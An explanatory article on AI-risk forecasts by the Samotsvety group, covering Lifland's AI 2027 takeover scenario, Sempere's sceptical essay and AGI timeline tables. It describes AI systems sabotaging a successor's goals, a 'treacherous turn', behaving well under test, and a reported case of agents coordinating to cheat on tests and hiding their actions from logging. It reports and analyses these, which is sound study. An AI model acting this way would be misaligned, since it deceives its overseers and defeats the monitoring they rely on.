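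For the scenario, Lifland's team built numerical models of when powerful AI would arrive and how fast it would improve, but had nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland told AXRP that he was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well", and that the team probably made the scenario's AI systems misaligned because most members already expected that outcome. He had tried a very simple model in which success depends on how much computing power a company spends on alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He thought the hard part was predicting which goals training is likely to produce, and he had no good way to do that. The third step therefore still depends largely on judgement, as it did in 2022.

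Lifland now has a more detailed account of how a takeover could happen. In *AI 2027*, the company hands its research over to AI systems, and a misaligned one uses this to give its successor goals that serve its own interests. Lifland hoped AI would help with alignment research, and the scenario shows how relying on that help could go wrong. The company sees signs of sabotage, which are a kind of warning shot, but in the worse of the story's two endings it carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind.

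The misaligned system has no need to escape. Outside the company it would have far less computing power, and somebody might catch it. If it stays, people first in the company and then in the government let it make more and more decisions because it makes them so well. Lifland is less sure what would happen if several companies had equally good systems, which he now thinks is more likely than the story's single leader.

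Lifland has moved his expected dates back since *AI 2027* came out, but his median for AGI, meaning AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, is still in the mid-2030s. That suggests a probability above 80% for the first step by 2100. Raising it to 95% and leaving the other five steps unchanged would give a 41% chance of takeover, though this is only an illustration because he may have changed the others too.

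Lifland also told AXRP that if a misaligned AI took control, he thought it was less than 50% likely to kill all humans. He said that keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources, so it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. It might also do so as part of a bargain with distant aliens who care about humans, with each side acting on its predictions of the other without any contact.

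The sixth step would still hold if people survived in this way. If AI systems moved people to Antarctica, one of the proposals Lifland mentioned, those people would be alive but have no say over the future. In 2022, he had already counted a takeover with survivors as a catastrophe if it destroyed humanity's potential.

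## Why was Nuño Sempere nearer 10 percent?

In January 2023, four months after the group published its forecasts, Nuño Sempere put the probability of doom at about 10% in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He also gave about a 40% chance to the first step in Carlsmith's chain, that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. He didn't define doom or give it a deadline, though the context suggests 2070.

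Sempere was mainly arguing against people who were nearly certain of catastrophe. He wrote that probabilities of 70% or 80% and above for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were "probably just incorrect". At least one of his Samotsvety colleagues had been that confident, giving the team's highest answer for takeover by 2100, 91.5%.

If both of Sempere's estimates are for the period to 2070, and doom requires APS systems, they imply about a 25% chance of doom once APS systems are feasible. Lifland's estimates for the same period imply about 46%, and Carlsmith's original estimates imply about 8%. So Sempere was much more worried about APS systems than Carlsmith had been in 2021. About half of the gap between Sempere and Lifland comes from Sempere thinking APS systems were less likely to become feasible by 2070.

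### Old concepts in long chains

Many of the arguments Sempere had absorbed went back to the 2000s, before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, took over the field. People then imagined something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable theory of its surroundings before acting. Or they imagined a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb. Sempere thought this was a good way to come up with things that could go wrong, but not to show that they will. He was unsure which of the old worries apply to the AI systems of the near future:

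- values alien to human ones
- a desire to dominate the world
- a tendency to end up maximising a single consistent goal
- skilled strategy, including the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to win
- self-improvement

Sempere's example of convincing reasoning that goes wrong is about the land value tax. Supporters argue that it can't distort anyone's decisions, because nobody can make more or less land in response to it. But somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and they can make mistakes. The economist David Friedman had also just pointed out a subtler problem with how the tax rewards people for improvements. If reasoning about concepts as ordinary as land and value can go wrong in these ways, Sempere saw little reason to trust long arguments about "intelligence" and "goals" thirty years ahead.

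Sempere makes a small slip of this kind in his own essay when he writes out APS as "advanced-power-seeking". Carlsmith's report treats whether such systems seek power as a later step.

A MIRI employee who worked on research communications replied at length to the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He thought deep learning had made matters worse because it produces capable systems whose makers don't understand much of what happens inside them. Sempere asked what he was comparing it with. A trained network tends to do the kinds of things its training reinforced, which seemed safer to Sempere than a machine built to maximise a formula that nobody knows how to write. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was far safer than an old-style self-improving AI of equal ability would be. The MIRI employee answered that GPT-3 wasn't AGI, so the fair comparison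 was between AGI built by deep learning and AGI built the old way.

In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere also invited criticism from The Motte, another discussion site. One reader there argued that training shows only that a network does what you want in the training situations. The network might do so for many reasons, and its behaviour elsewhere depends on which one applies. Testing may not reveal the reason, since a very capable system could recognise a simulation and behave well until it was over. This is a good reply on deep learning in general, but it doesn't support the specific items on Sempere's list, because not knowing a system's goals isn't in itself a reason to think that ruling the world is one of them.

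Sempere also thought that AI doom probably requires several separate things to go wrong. For instance, a big AI catastrophe and human extinction following from it seemed to him to be distinct steps. A calculation like Carlsmith's may give a low number because the method is biased, as Soares argued, or because the disaster really does require all those steps. Sempere felt social pressure to treat Soares's objection as having settled the question, but he preferred to give each explanation some weight.

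For illustration, suppose the multiplication gives 5%, and you think there is an even chance that the method is biased and that a better one would give 40%. Your estimate should then be 22.5%. The MIRI employee largely agreed on this point. He found Soares's arguments persuasive but thought "debunked" was too strong, and said that people have to look at the problem itself to see whether the risk depends on many things going wrong.

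Other ways of dividing up the problem may be biased in the opposite direction. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) discusses a method that lists the ways humanity could survive and treats the remaining probability as doom. Any route to survival missing from the list then counts towards doom. The commentary's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems instead of one.

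### How powerful, and how soon?

One common argument is that an unlimited intelligence would be extremely dangerous to humanity, so AI will eventually reach a dangerous level if it keeps improving. Sempere accepted this, but thought it supported few conclusions about the next few decades. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will exceed human intelligence would not show when the dangers of vastly greater intelligence will appear. He expected those dangers to appear first in limited, less harmful forms.

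A commenter on the EA Forum quoted a similar complaint from the AI researcher Katja Grace. She suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. For example, if a pause in AI development can't last forever, they count it as no pause at all. She added that this diagnosis was quite possibly unfair. The commenter also thought takeover stories leave out practical obstacles. An AI that plans to release an engineered disease needs materials, a laboratory and working designs, and people can fight back or cut the power. Many different takeover plans could fail for the same few reasons.

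The MIRI employee expected AI to become dangerous soon after it reached human level. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable, and he expected it to pass human scientists in much the same way. Another commenter pointed out that this assumes a sudden jump in ability, which many AI safety researchers dispute. Without the jump, people would have time to study weaker systems and correct mistakes, and Sempere's lower estimate would be easier to defend.

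Sempere also saw some chance that AGI would arrive and change less than people expect. A system could meet a forecasting site's definition of AGI, and would have looked like magic to earlier generations, yet people might adapt to it as they did to electricity and social media. He was willing to concede that AGI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but that didn't mean he expected it to change everything. Samotsvety's 81% for TAI could therefore include cases where AI has an effect on that scale but isn't able to take over.

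How quickly society changes after AGI also depends on what slows its adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives an argument for a short delay. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to run them, but AGI could do that work itself and train the staff. The post also calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay. Sempere's scenario is more plausible if regulation does cause a long delay, though slow adoption in ordinary offices would be weak evidence of what AI could do inside the companies that build it.

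### From a model's answer to a forecast

Sempere distinguished a model's output, which assumes that the model's structure and inputs are right, from an all-things-considered probability, which allows for their being wrong. For example, he might put his own assumptions into Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive and get a probability, but he would then add uncertainty because the model itself could be wrong. He had the impression that some of the most worried people skip this step.

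A forecaster's adjustments can matter more than the model, as an example from outside Samotsvety shows. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* uses a common shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes how its writer first assigned probabilities to eleven claims and calculated a 37.5% chance of doom. That seemed far too high to him, so he cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for things the model left out. A year later, his model gave 42.22% and his overall estimate was 17.42%.

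The model's output had barely changed, but the writer's overall estimate was five times as high because he now thought his earlier discount was "completely wrong". With the old discount, the new output would have given him only about 4%.

Sempere never said how large his own discount was. He applied it partly because nobody knows whether people can forecast developments decades ahead with any accuracy. He also thought that surprises such as pandemics and wars would mostly delay AGI, for instance by disrupting supply chains. But uncertainty can also raise an estimate, since AI might turn out to be dangerous in a way that nobody had expected. Sempere wrote that the higher someone's probability is, the more unknowns should pull it towards 50%. By the same reasoning, they should pull a 10% estimate up.

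### Who stays to argue?

Sempere was especially persuaded by an argument about who spends time on the subject. Suppose a hundred clever people hear the case for AI risk. Ten find it convincing, and some of them spend years improving it and answering objections. The other ninety think it is nonsense and go back to their jobs. A newcomer finds a polished case on one side and a few hasty objections on the other, and would find the same thing even if the ninety were right.

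The essay develops this point by quoting a casual discussion among unnamed Samotsvety members. The discussion compares AI risk with Christian apologetics, libertarianism and Marxism, whose supporters often sincerely believe that their opponents haven't heard the best arguments. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders' case can look stronger to a fair-minded outsider. One participant, for example, needed a little time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence and see through them.

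The people who leave may be the ones most worth hearing. Examples in the discussion include neuroscientists who doubt that adding layers to a network will produce the relevant abilities, machine learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy experts who expect AI to be basically safe. If asked for reasons on the spot, one of them would probably give a weak answer, and someone who works on AI risk would have a good reply. But the engineer might have a much better answer after working on the question for several years, as the other side has.

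Debating people one at a time makes the imbalance harder to notice. Sempere had heard some enthusiasts say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their view, and that they can win each one over individually. A commenter on the essay illustrated this with made-up numbers. If each sceptic brings 20 pieces of evidence and faces 50 from the other side, the sceptic loses every time. All the sceptics together might have 100 pieces, but nobody would know unless somebody collected them.

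Sempere also suspected social pressure. He thought it significant that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often become more worried about AI. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people linked to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. He thought that isolating people from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or not. A former CFAR co-founder had written that one purpose of the workshops was to make people afraid of AI. The MIRI employee said he had attended two and neither seemed dishonest. Sempere added that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had tried to fix these problems, and he didn't expect his experience to apply to everyone.

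### Does the selection argument justify a lower number?

The argument undermines the step from "our side wins the debates" to "our side is right", but it doesn't show that the worried people are wrong, a limit acknowledged in the Samotsvety discussion. One participant had once relied on a large archive of arguments for evolution and against creationism, and in that debate the side with the better-prepared case was right. New scientific theories also start with a few committed supporters, and some turn out to be true.

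The participant suggested looking instead at whether people move towards a view as they learn more. But that evidence can mislead in the same way, because people who already find a view plausible are more likely to keep reading about it.

The MIRI employee doubted that selection had much effect here. People had been arguing about AI risk for decades, he wrote, so even a tenfold difference in effort would matter less for finding the thousandth argument than for finding the tenth. He also thought many people had incentives to play down the danger, especially machine learning researchers, who far outnumber those working on AI risk. MIRI was started to build AGI quickly and changed course when its founder became worried. Peter Thiel, an early donor, later stopped funding it because he found it too gloomy.

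Sempere replied that MIRI paid someone to communicate its research, but no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue that MIRI was wrong. The employee mentioned a list he had published of reasons to worry less. He also warned that nobody could ever persuade Sempere that the risk is high if Sempere dismissed people who give mostly arguments for doom as one-sided and assumed that people who give both sides can't be very worried. Sempere said that experiments, proofs and very strong arguments would still change his mind, and that he suspected no conspiracy. A community can produce one-sided evidence even if every member is honest, as medieval theologians did when they wrote proof after proof of God's existence.

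Sempere makes the stronger case on whether the bias exists, but he gives no way to measure it. One commenter said worries like these were already part of why they put the risk at about 5%, so the essay gave them no reason to go lower. Another asked why people settle on one in 20 rather than one in 1,000, and suspected that 5% often just means "can't rule it out". The same could be said of Sempere's 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside AI labs 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor.

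Sempere didn't find 10% reassuring. He thought the gap between his view and more pessimistic views made little practical difference, except that he cared somewhat more about other dangers. He favoured measures such as bunkers that could help in many kinds of disaster, including ones nobody has thought of.

Sempere feared that the AI safety community would swamp his essay with rebuttals, but later said this hadn't happened. The essay received 438 points on the EA Forum, compared with 175 for Samotsvety's AI forecasts.

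### Questions he wanted the team to ask

Sempere suggested several ways for Samotsvety to divide up its future forecasts on AGI. In the first three, a forecaster answers each question on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

- **By importance:** Will AGI be a big deal? Will it lead to problems? Will those problems be existential?
- **By amount of harm:** Will AI keep advancing? Will this cause social problems, then a great catastrophe, then human extinction?
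- **By whether the worried people are right:** Are we right about AGI? Does that make it dangerous? Will it lead to extinction?
- **By trust in a model:** What probability does the model give? Are its concepts good enough to support the reasoning? What is the risk if they aren't?

A longer version of the last one also asks whether the model is roughly correct and whether its unstated assumptions will hold. This is the most useful of the four, because it makes forecasters write down the discount that Sempere left vague. If *m* is the model's answer, *q* the chance that the model is sound and *r* the risk if it isn't, the overall probability is:

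*P* = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

For example, suppose a model puts the risk at 35% and a forecaster gives the model a 60% chance of being sound. The forecaster's overall estimate would be 23% if they put the risk at 5% when the model is wrong, and 33% if they put it at 30%. Distrusting the model therefore lowers the estimate much only if the forecaster also thinks the risk is low when the model is wrong.

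The two versions that end in extinction cover less than Samotsvety's 2022 questions did, because they leave out takeovers with survivors.

### What later AI systems have shown

Sempere worried that his distrust of other people's arguments might leave him unable to learn from them, so he listed other ways to change his mind. He could check which views had best predicted AI progress, try the latest models himself, or rely on people he already trusted for other reasons.

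Progress since 2023 most directly affects his 40% probability of APS systems by 2070. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and developing faster than people can anticipate. With more than forty years left, 40% now looks much too low. Raising it to 95% and keeping his 25% chance of doom if such systems are built would put the overall chance of doom at about 24%, almost the same as the group's figure for takeover.

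Some of the old worries also fit today's systems better than Sempere expected. A recent EA Forum post describes 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take tests separately. They set up a message board without permission, used it to coordinate cheating, and found ways to stop OpenAI from logging what they did. Sempere had doubted that this sort of skilled strategy would carry over to near-term systems. But cheating on a test is much less serious than a treacherous turn, in which an AI waits for a chance to seize power, and the episode fits his prediction that dangers would appear first in a limited form.

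Incidents like this also weaken the selection argument a little, because they are evidence about what AI systems do and not just about who argues well. But Sempere thought selection affected which evidence comes to light as well as which arguments, and people who worry about AI are more likely to look for such incidents and write about them.

The 10% is from January 2023 and may not be his view today. He has since worked on the newsletter of Sentinel, a team that watches for early signs of large catastrophes. Sentinel uses language models to sort through millions of news items a week, and its forecasters attach probabilities to some of what they find. This work fits his doubts about forecasts that look decades ahead and his desire for protection against many kinds of disaster.

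### The other members' numbers

Apart from Lifland's 35%, Samotsvety's September 2022 post attaches no risk figure to a named member.

Yagudin described part of his thinking in the comments, without giving a probability. A survey of researchers who work on language and AI had surprised him and moved him somewhat away from short timelines and high risk. One of its results conflicted with a premise of Kokotajlo's argument that powerful AI would come soon. Lifland, a fellow founder of the team, gave such surveys little weight because he thought most AI experts hadn't considered the question carefully.

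Samotsvety (2024) later published six anonymous individual forecasts of whether AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. One is 10%, but nothing connects it to Sempere.

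## How do the forecasts depend on when AGI arrives?

Most people who have estimated the risk for different arrival dates think AGI is more dangerous the sooner it arrives. In September 2022, Lifland gave a 65% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived before 2025, falling to 45% if it arrived after 2060. Four months later, Samotsvety published much earlier dates for AGI, giving about even odds that it arrives by 2041. Using those dates with Lifland's figures raises his overall estimate of the risk by only two percentage points, but far more of the risk then comes from AGI that arrives before 2030.

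### Eight forecasts from January 2023

In early 2023, Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, was preparing a review of forecasts and asked Samotsvety to update its own. The forecasters met on 21 January, and three days later Samotsvety published eight anonymous sets of answers.

The forecasters used a new definition of AGI, based on an adversarial Turing test in which judges sincerely try to unmask the machine and human contestants sincerely try to show that they are human. The human standard is someone who knows more than 95% of the population does and can consult experts. To pass, the machine has to persuade at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the contestants. With ten judges and nine contestants, for example, at least five judges would each have to rate it above at least three of the people.

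Samotsvety noted that judges in this test might still be able to identify a machine long after it had become enormously capable and valuable. The organisers therefore told the forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit" and not to worry about odd cases.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | no year |
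| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | no year |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The eight forecasters' mean date for a 50% chance of AGI is 2041, and their median is 2038. The mean is later because F8 and F9 chose later dates than the other six, who all chose years from 2034 to 2039.

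Another problem with averaging dates came up in the comments on Samotsvety's update, where a reader called EdoArad argued that forecasters are about as likely to guess double the true wait as half of it. That favours the geometric mean of the waiting times, which gives 2040 for the 50% dates when counting from 2023. Samotsvety also published a geometric mean, but of the calendar years themselves. Years like 2034 and 2060 are so close in proportion that it came out at 2041, the same as the ordinary average.

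David Atkinson, who was adding the forecasts to Epoch's review, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and pooled the curves using the geometric mean of odds. He got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, and the chance reached 50% in 2043. His figure for 2100 is probably too high, because a gamma distribution always climbs to 100% eventually and at least two of the forecasters didn't think AGI was certain to arrive.

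Those two are F1 and F6, who put the chance that AGI ever arrives at between 80% and 90%, so they gave no year by which it would be 90% likely. Both allowed for other catastrophes that humanity might not recover from. F6 added that advanced AI would make some of these more likely, for instance if it became part of nuclear command and control. The mean of 2164 excludes both forecasters, which makes the group look more confident that AGI will arrive than it was.

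The 31% probability of AGI by 2030 also depends on Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The forecasters thought AGI by then would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded the island. If they meant a proportional increase, that would raise the 31% to about 37%.

The rows are not linked to named members. Sempere was one of the three people who posted the update, and in the same month he gave APS systems a 40% chance of being feasible by 2070. Yet every row gives AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. He may have submitted no forecast, thought a system could count as AGI without being an APS system, or been inconsistent.

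### A change of mind or a change of question?

In September 2022 the group had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. By 2023 the chance for 2100 had risen modestly, to 81%. The chance for late 2042 had risen much more, to about 51%, judging by a straight line between the 2023 means for 2030 and 2050. Even F9's estimate comes to about 36% by the same method, whereas the lowest answer in 2022 was 10%.

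The pooling method doesn't explain this, since using Lifland's 2022 method changes the 2023 figures by a point or less. New members probably don't explain it either. Two of the ten people Samotsvety credits with forecasts or discussion, Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur, were not among the eleven in 2022, but Samotsvety describes the two sets of forecasters as very similar.

The team gave three reasons for the change:

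- The forecasters had spent more time on the arguments, including Sempere's worry about who stays to argue.
- They relied less on general rules for events that have never happened and more on how AI might progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan.
- They had used the latest AI systems a lot and seen what other people were building with them. Microsoft was also in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

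The second reason could account for a large shift. One of those general rules is Laplace's law, which uses only the length of time people have tried and failed. After *n* years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next *m* years at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). If AI research began in 1956, *n* was 67 in 2023, and the rule gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2030 and 28% by 2050, compared with the group's 31% and 63%. Some of the forecasters still gave substantial weight to rules like this, so the others must have been much more optimistic about AI progress.

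The definition had also changed. The FTX definition used in 2022 requires AI to transform the world, and a machine could pass a Turing test years before that happened. If nobody had changed their mind, the forecasters would have to expect a gap of about 12 years between the two events, because the 2023 forecasts reach 32% around the end of 2030. Twelve years is long but not absurd, since Sempere thought people might adapt to AGI as they had to electricity.

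The new definition could also have made the dates later. A commenter called aogara pointed out that AI might transform the economy, or become able to take over the world, while judges could still tell it from a person. In that case the forecasters had changed their minds by more than the difference between their forecasts. He wanted forecasts of economic effects or of the catastrophe itself, and suggested asking when the world's energy use would first exceed 130% of every earlier year's. Yagudin replied that the forecasters had followed the spirit of the definition. The commenter accepted this up to a point, but thought the idea of AGI they all had in mind was flawed in important ways, because a system could have great economic effects without being very dangerous.

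The forecasters probably did change their minds, since the team said so and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. We can't know by how much, because nobody asked them both questions at the same time.

### Lifland's risk for each arrival date

Five days after posting the group's 2022 forecasts, Lifland started a poll on how the risk varies with when AGI arrives, a question he thought earlier surveys had neglected. He gave his own answers, which he called exploratory, in *Forecasting thread* (2022) under the username elifland. The last column is the product of his two probabilities.

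| AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Added to total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |

The total is 50.45%. Lifland started from an overall risk of about 50% and very roughly translated his intuitions into the rows, so the match shows that his numbers are consistent but isn't extra evidence that they are right.

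He divided the 50% chance of success into three routes, and thought extra time would help them by different amounts.

In the first route, which accounts for 10 points, alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety work is enough. When AGI arrives then matters little, though a very early arrival might hurt a bit.

The second route, worth 20 points, is hard technical work without much help from governments, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones. Lifland guessed that the date matters most for this route, because a later arrival gives researchers more time and the field longer to grow. But he wasn't sure how much difference it would make. Some of the most useful research may require studying powerful systems, and on certain assumptions a later AGI would leave less time to do that. For example, if chips kept getting cheaper while the key ideas were missing,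 AI might go from weak to very strong soon after someone found them.

The third route is also worth 20 points. It combines technical work with governance that slows AI down, so that people can spend a long time with systems that are useful for research but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether a later AGI would help or hurt this route, but on balance he thought it would help slightly. A later AGI might bring more warning shots, which could persuade governments to act. But by then the leading developers might not care about alignment and might refuse to cooperate.

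His rows imply that these two routes depend quite heavily on when AGI arrives. If the first route contributes 10 points regardless of the date, the other two must contribute 25 points for AGI before 2025 and 45 points for AGI after 2060.

Lifland's figures mix the danger caused by AGI's arrival date with what that date would reveal about the world, so they don't imply that delaying AGI by a few decades would cut the risk by 20 points. If AGI had arrived in 2024, people would have had little time to prepare, but they would also have learned that AGI was easier to build than most experts thought and that abilities can jump suddenly. Both lessons would be bad news even if somebody then managed to arrange a delay. A deliberate delay would also have its own effects, such as changing who leads the race, and the figures don't separate these out.

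A reader asked whether the numbers assumed that misaligned AGI always causes a catastrophe. Lifland said they didn't. He thought humanity would very likely have to solve alignment at some point to achieve its potential, but the first misaligned AGI might not be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially if "AGI" meant a fairly weak system. Another reader asked what he meant by AGI, and got no answer.

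### Why 50 percent and not 35?

Two weeks before the poll, Lifland had put misaligned takeover at 35%. The two figures fit together better than they seem to.

The 35% was for takeover by 2100 and included a 20% chance that nobody could build APS systems by then. If they can be built by then, the figure is 44%. The poll's figures have no such discount because they have no end date. Lifland's chances for the five periods add up to 100%, as if AGI were certain to arrive eventually. The other six points can come from catastrophes that aren't misaligned takeovers.

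The rows also fit his review of Carlsmith's report, where he guessed a 35% to 40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 by any route. AGI that arrives before 2060 accounts for 33 of the 50 percentage points, and arrivals in the 2060s would add a few more.

### How other people voted

About 40 people on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, answered each question in Lifland's poll. They were more worried than Lifland about AGI arriving early and less worried about it arriving late.

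| AGI arrives | Lifland | Median vote (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 65% | 86% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 72% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 65% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 45% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 34% |

These medians count each person once, even if they voted twice. Kokotajlo, for example, voted twice because he hadn't realised that the two sites shared a poll. Lifland's is the only Samotsvety name among the voters, though some used pseudonyms. The voters were readers of two forums where many people worry about AI, so the medians don't represent forecasters in general.

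The voters disagreed far more about how likely a catastrophe was than about whether it would be less likely if AGI arrived later. Katja Grace gave a 12% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and 4% if it arrived after 2060. Kokotajlo gave 90% and 50% for the same periods. For AGI before 2025, estimates ranged from 3% to 99%.

At least two voters thought a late AGI would be the most dangerous. One put the risk at 25% if AGI arrives before 2025, 15% if it arrives in the 2030s, and 45% if it arrives after 2060. The other put it at 28% before 2025 and 63% after 2060. Neither explained why, but Lifland's worry about less cooperative developers would be one reason to vote that way.

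### Earlier dates with the same risks

We can check how much an earlier arrival of AGI matters on its own by keeping Lifland's risk for each period and using the 2023 forecasts in place of his probabilities that AGI arrives in that period.

This requires assuming a 5% chance of AGI before 2025, because the 2023 table gives no figure for that period. That leaves 26% for 2025 to 2030. It also requires assuming that the chance of AGI by a given date rises in a straight line from 2030 to 2050, and in another from 2050 to 2100. All remaining probability goes into "after 2060". The last assumption is that Lifland meant roughly the same thing by AGI as the 2023 forecasters did.

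| AGI arrives | Lifland's chances, 2022 | Samotsvety's chances, 2023 | Risk if it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1% | 5% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 26% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 16% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 33% | 45% |

The total risk rises from 50.45% to 52.5%. Changing the assumed 5% to 1% or 10% moves the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Whatever dates are used, the total must stay between 45% and 65%, the lowest and highest risks in the table.

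The poll's medians vary more with the date, so they are a tougher test. They give a total of about 49% with Lifland's dates and about 54% with the 2023 dates, still a difference of only five points.

A small chance that AGI never arrives would affect the total more than the earlier dates do. F1 and F6 put that chance at 10% to 20%. If 10 points were moved from the "after 2060" row to "never" and assigned no risk from AGI, the total would fall by 4.5 points, to 48%.

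Changing the AGI dates mostly changes how soon the danger comes, while the total risk stays almost the same. AGI arriving before 2030 contributes about 5 percentage points of risk with Lifland's own dates and about 19 with the 2023 dates. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to spend money on AI safety this decade or save it for later.

The 2022 answers gave only a range, 12% to 28%, for the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and an existential catastrophe follows. The new dates allow a single estimate. The 2023 means suggest about a 70% chance of AGI by 2070, and multiplying that by the group's 38% gives 27%. This figure is rough because the two surveys defined AGI differently.

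### How the dates look in December 2026

The group has not published a newer set of AGI dates, but Lifland has kept forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of his median, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

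| When he made the forecast | His median for AGI |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2035 |

In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. By July 2022 he had seen AI do much better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, which is the sort of influence Sempere was worried about. His later moves followed work on his team's numerical models, including the discovery of mistakes in one of them.

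These are medians of very wide distributions. In the interview with AXRP, Lifland forecast an earlier milestone, an AI that can fully take over coding at an AI company. He gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance of taking until the late 2030s or beyond. One reason for the long tail is that companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and researchers at the current rate. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, progress will probably slow and the wait could be long.

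Then his dates moved earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, his median for full automation of coding moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. His median for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2033. In August it moved slightly earlier still.

The biggest change came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

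All the forecasters on Lifland's team now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone falls short of AGI because it covers only AI research. But Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time between full automation of coding and AGI was about 15 months. If that still holds, he should expect AGI well before 2030. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave only a 31% chance of AGI before 2030.

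Other forecasters expect a longer wait. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, reports that Metaculus users put even odds on AGI by 2033 as of February 2026. (The review lists Samotsvety's 2023 forecast under the same definition as the Metaculus one, which includes robotic skills. Samotsvety's test has no robots in it.)

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, expects AGI much later than that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. In the survey, AGI means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human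 labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), compared with 63% for Samotsvety more than three years earlier. Part of the gap may come from the question's requirement that most of the panel agree, which might take years after AGI arrives.

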